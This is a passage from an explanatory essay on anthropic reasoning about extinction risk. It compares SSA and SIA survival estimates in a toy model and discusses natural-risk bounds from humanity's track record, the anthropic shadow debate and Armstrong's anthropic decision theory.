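The 0.1 in the third column is the average share of the reference class that people at our stage make up if we are alone in a safe world. In that case, our civilisation expands with probability 0.9, and people at our stage are then only about a millionth of the class. With probability 0.1 it fails, and they are the whole class. The average share is therefore 0.9 × 10^-6 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1.

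For SIA, and for SSA with observers before expansion, our chance of survival is the average of the expansion probabilities, using these weights:

SSA, observers before expansion: (1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.0001 + 0.905 × 0.0001) ÷ 2.905 = 31%

SIA: (1 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.0001 + 905 × 0.0001) ÷ 907 = 0.11%

For SSA with all observers, nearly all of the weight of 0.1 comes from histories in which our civilisation fails, so we can't just multiply it by 0.9. The histories in which we expand contribute only about 10^-6, mostly from the safe world where we are alone. Dividing this by 2.005 gives a chance of about 1 in 2 million that we expand.

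| Rule and class | Survival | Non-hard Intelligence | Survival if we ignore the empty sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| SSA, observers before expansion | 31% | 31% | 45% |
| SSA, all observers | 1 in 2 million | 45% | 1 in a million |
| SIA | 0.1% | 99.8% | 45% |

SIA and SSA with a reference class of all observers both make our survival very unlikely, but for different reasons. SIA doesn't change the probability of survival until the empty sky rules out the crowded safe world, as in the SIA doomsday argument. Under SSA with all observers, the empty sky hardly affects the estimate, which is low because of the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N.

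The two also differ on whether there are many other civilisations. SIA makes us almost certain that there are, while SSA with all observers gives nearly even odds. So someone who accepts a pessimistic forecast from one can't cite the other as confirmation.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others as they were.

| Change | Survival: SSA, before expansion | Survival: SSA, all observers | Survival: SIA |
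|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 1 in 2 million | 0.1% |
| Expansion adds 100 units of observers instead of a million | 31% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Doomed worlds have a prior of 1% instead of 50% | 88% | 1 in 130,000 | 9% |
| Civilisations in doomed worlds expand with probability 0.01 | 45% | 1 in 1.2 million | 45% |

The size of the possible future affects the risk estimate only if the reference class includes the people who would live in it. Under SSA with a reference class of all observers, the chance of survival is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the possible future, regardless of what might kill us. A possible future of 10^12 units would reduce that chance to about 1 in 2 trillion.

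The last row is more surprising, because making doomed worlds slightly less deadly raises our chance of survival under SIA from 0.1 to 45 per cent. If a thousand civilisations each had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, we should expect to see about ten that had done so, and an empty sky would be very unlikely. The crowded doomed world then fits the evidence badly too, so under SIA most of the probability falls on the two worlds where we are alone.

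But this reassuring result depends on allowing only two possible numbers of civilisations. If we add a third possibility, 100 civilisations, and make all six combinations equally likely, SIA favours a doomed world with 100 civilisations, and our chance of survival drops from 45 to about 3 per cent. In a model that allows every number of civilisations, as Olson and Ord's does, some number will always be large enough for SIA to favour and small enough that we would still see an empty sky.

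### Why the published figures can't be averaged

The published estimates are of different quantities. Leslie's calculation concerns the total number of human births, Olson and Ord's concerns the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands, and the studies of evolutionary timing concern how often a planet produces intelligence. Averaging a 99 per cent probability of few births with an 89 per cent probability of very rare intelligence would therefore not give a compromise estimate of either.

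Some of the high figures are not bad news. Under SSA, with observers before expansion as the reference class, our chance of survival in the toy model is 45 per cent if intelligence is hard to evolve, but 0.01 per cent if it isn't. Evidence that intelligence is rare therefore improves our prospects. If we counted rarity as a danger when averaging the figures, this evidence would wrongly make our prospects look worse.

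The estimates also rest on incompatible assumptions. Cook, for example, assumes that at least 1 per cent of civilisations expand, which excludes the worlds that make the SIA doomsday argument so pessimistic.

Averaging between rules, as Carlsmith suggests, makes sense if we apply each rule to the same question in the same model. Someone who gives equal credence to SIA and to SSA with observers before expansion as the reference class would put our chance of survival at about 16 per cent.

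### How long humans have lasted

We can also estimate the risk of extinction from how long humans have already survived. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, do this for natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including any we haven't discovered. They assume a constant annual risk μ. The chance of surviving for t years is then:

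likelihood = e^(−μt)

If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, humans would have had about one chance in a million of lasting 200,000 years. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given them one chance in ten. The table shows the annual risks that would give these chances of survival for three track records.

| Track record | Annual risk with a likelihood of one in ten | Annual risk with a likelihood of one in a million |
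|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, if older fossils count, 315,000 years | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. These are statements about likelihoods, so someone with a strong prior belief in a high risk could still disagree. The figures for the genus *Homo* are lower, but several of its species died out while the genus survived, so its record is evidence of how long some kind of human lasts, not how long our species will.

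Other evidence is consistent with these limits. The highest extinction rate the paper cites for a typical mammal species is 1.8 per million years. Mass extinctions have occurred only about once every 30 million years, even counting 13 lesser ones along with the five major ones.

The track record contains no information about dangers that our ancestors didn't face. The paper's argument that these dangers are greater than natural ones depends on examples such as the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one in a thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk that year was more than four times the highest limit on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and there is no long record to check it against.

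The limits still help us interpret the other forecasts. Simpson's annual risk of about 0.2 per cent is 28 times the highest natural limit, so if his figure is right, nearly all of the danger must be new. Natural disasters are also unlikely to explain the doomed worlds in the toy model. At a natural risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, a civilisation that needed 1,000 years to start expanding would have a 93 per cent chance of surviving that long, and natural disasters would take about 130,000 years to eliminate all but one civilisation in 10,000. If something stops nearly every civilisation like ours, it is more likely to be a danger they create or an obstacle to space travel than a natural disaster.

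### The anthropic shadow

One objection to using a track record in this way is that we could not have found a fatal catastrophe in our own past, so its absence may not be evidence about the risk. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) call the range of disasters we could not have observed the anthropic shadow, and argue that it leads us to underestimate the risks.

Their simplest model has one period, in which a catastrophe happens with probability P. If it happens, humans survive it with probability Q. The proportion of surviving histories that contain a catastrophe is:

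P × Q ÷ (1 − P + P × Q)

Suppose P is one half and Q is one tenth. Catastrophes then happen in half of all histories but in only one in 11 histories that leave survivors. The true chance is 5.5 times what survivors would estimate from their record. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the record gives us no reason for confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

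They expect the problem to affect hazards that could have destroyed us or our ancestors, that are poorly understood, and that we study mainly through traces on the Earth. Examples include asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the problem. Astronomers can count the asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit today, and the Moon preserves a better record of impacts than the Earth does, although its craters are hard to date.

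Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test their own limits for this bias. They suppose that early humans did not yet count as observers, and that some further step, such as language or writing, had to happen first. If this step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the highest limit only from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 a year, however improbable the step is. The change is small because, when extinction usually comes quickly, the few species that become observers must do so quickly too. If the typical species lasted 1,000 years, a typical observer would find a past of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

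The correction becomes large only if the step takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years. Every observer would then have a long past like ours, so that past would not be evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. With an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about one in 500 million (they give one in 200 million). To prefer this explanation, we would have to think it even less likely than that that humans could have developed science early. Yet art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

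### Whether the shadow cancels

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. Given that we survived, our past probably contains fewer catastrophes than the true chance would suggest. But our survival is also evidence that the chance is low, and the two effects cancel. On his view, we shouldn't use the factor of 5.5 to estimate the risk, because it describes what survivors should expect to find if they already know the true chance, whereas we are trying to infer the chance from what we have found.

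An example with two possible eruption probabilities shows the cancellation. Suppose the probability that a supervolcano erupts in any given period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and life has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption. After eleven periods, life still exists and the rocks show exactly one eruption.

| What we learn | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Life survived eleven periods | 281 to 1 in favour of the lower chance |
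| There was one eruption, given that life survived | 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher chance |
| Both | 72 to 1 in favour of the lower chance |

If we considered only the second row, we would think eruptions are much more common than the record suggests. The combined odds are 72 to 1, however deadly the eruptions are. We would get exactly the same odds from a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses, if its chance of heads were either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

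Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian called Jill, who would exist whatever happened on Earth. She learns everything Jack, an Earthling, knows about Earth's history. She can clearly treat Earth's survival as evidence, and the only thing Jack knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect Jack's opinion of volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online essay, also concludes that the simple method of estimating catastrophic risks is probably sound.

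He also reconsiders Eddington's net. If someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of its holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Similarly, we could not have observed our own extinction, but that doesn't settle whether our being here is evidence about the risk.

If there are many planets, that depends on the rule and the reference class. Suppose that observers appear only after the eleventh period. Every observer then lives on a planet that has survived, so under SSA survival has a likelihood of 1 whichever chance is correct. Only the second row of the table counts, and the shadow remains. If instead equal numbers of observers live after each period that life survives, and the reference class includes all those in the eleven periods, SSA favours the lower chance by about 13 to 1. SIA favours it by 72 to 1 in both cases.

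A supporter of SSA should therefore accept that the anthropic shadow is real for the billions of years before the Earth had any observers, for the same reason that our own evolution doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. It would be inconsistent to accept that reasoning about evolution and reject it for asteroids that would have prevented our evolution. But for the last 200,000 years, the shadow is weak if early humans belong to the reference class, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' correction for the bias in effect excludes them.

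Thomas avoids choosing a class by adopting a different principle, that someone who knows who and where he is should match his expectations to the known chances, whatever this implies about people who don't know who they are. Allowing for the time humans took to become observers then multiplies every likelihood by the same constant, so the track record calculation needs no correction for bias and the limit of 1 in 14,000 stands. But Jill could equally treat the evolution of intelligence on the Earth as evidence that it evolves easily, provided she hadn't chosen the Earth because it had intelligent life. Anyone who uses Thomas's argument against the shadow has to explain why Jack couldn't do the same.

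### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

We may still be able to agree on what to do even if we can't agree on the probabilities. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) proposes that we decide without asking how probable it is that we are in one situation or another. We would use only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds, what we care about, and the fact that people in identical situations will make the same choice.

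He illustrates this with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which Beauty is woken once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. At each awakening, a machine offers to sell her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. She can't tell the awakenings apart, so if she pays £x once, she pays it every time. Armstrong treats her Monday and Tuesday selves as different people and asks what Beauty, before the experiment begins, would want them to do.

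A total utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing. If Beauty is one, she counts the profit from both coupons on tails:

expected value = ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below 67p. An average utilitarian cares about the average wellbeing of the people who exist, so two profits of the same size count no more than one:

expected value = ½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

She should buy only below 50p. We would expect these prices from someone who gives tails a probability of 2/3, as under SIA, or 1/2, as under SSA with only the awakenings in the reference class. But both women think the coin is fair and disagree only about how to count the winnings.

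For Armstrong, the puzzling choice of whom to include in the reference class becomes a choice of whom to care about. Suppose the average utilitarian also cares about ten people who aren't in the experiment. Her average now covers 12 people on tails and 11 on heads, so the population no longer doubles on tails and cancels the doubled profit. The highest price she will pay rises to about 65p, and it approaches 67p as the number of other people grows. In the same way, SSA approaches SIA's answer when the reference class contains many people outside the experiment.

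Selfish people can act as under either SIA or SSA, depending on whom they count as themselves. Suppose a machine creates one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. If you care only about your own body, you give no weight to a world where somebody else was created instead of you, and you act as under SIA. If you regard any identical person created alone as yourself, you act as under SSA.

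Armstrong applies the same method to the doomsday argument. Suppose that event X would ensure humanity's survival, and that event Y is just as probable but has nothing to do with survival. You can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if X happens and one that pays £1 if Y happens. A total utilitarian is indifferent, but an average utilitarian prefers the coupon for Y, because a pound raises the average more when fewer people ever live. If both events have a probability of one half, and the number of people who ever live is 200 billion if humanity dies out early and 200 trillion if it survives, she values the coupon for Y about 500 times as highly. She considers survival as likely as before, even though her choice looks like a belief in doom.

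This explains convincingly how a person could bet as if they believed the doomsday argument without believing it. It doesn't tell us what to believe, so advice about coupons may not satisfy someone who wants to know whether humanity will last. The argument from the empty sky also still applies to total utilitarians. They act as if they held SIA, so in the toy model they choose as though our chance of survival were 0.1 per cent.

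Combining the two approaches carelessly leads to double counting, because the number of people in our position then raises both the probability and the stakes, when it should raise only one of them. If Beauty gives tails a probability of 2/3 because of SIA, and also counts both profits because her choices go together, she would pay up to 80p. At 75p, she would lose an average of 12.5p each time the experiment was run.

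### When a high risk estimate should change a choice

A high risk of extinction can leave the best choice unchanged. Suppose civilisations in our position can carry out one of two projects. The first benefits each person who lives before expansion, and the second gives the same benefit to each person who lives afterwards. A total utilitarian in the toy model acts as though we have a 0.11 per cent chance of expanding, but expansion would add a million units of people. The second project is therefore worth about 1,100 times as much as the first. If expansion added only 100 units, the first project would be better.

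An average utilitarian who cares about everyone would choose the present project even with a million units at stake, because a benefit to everyone in a vast population raises the average no more than a benefit to everyone in a small one. She would value the future project only about half as much as the present one.

The high risk estimate is nearly irrelevant to choices that matter only if we expand, such as whether to keep distant galaxies free for later generations to decide about. SIA gives a 99.8 per cent probability to the crowded doomed world, but hardly any civilisations expand there. If we do expand, SIA gives a 91 per cent probability that we were alone in a safe world. SSA with observers before expansion as the reference class puts that probability at over 99.9 per cent. Two people who disagree greatly about the risk should therefore make almost the same plans in case we survive.

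The estimate matters more when we choose precautions. Suppose a precaution halves the chance of failure in a safe world but is useless in a doomed one. It adds 2.5 percentage points to our chance of survival under the prior, but less than 0.01 points under SIA. A precaution that also halved the chance of failure in a doomed world would add about 50 points under SIA. If we trust the SIA estimate, we should look for precautions that most civilisations would not have tried, because the obvious ones have presumably failed. If one precaution works best in both safe and doomed worlds, we should choose it whichever estimate is right.
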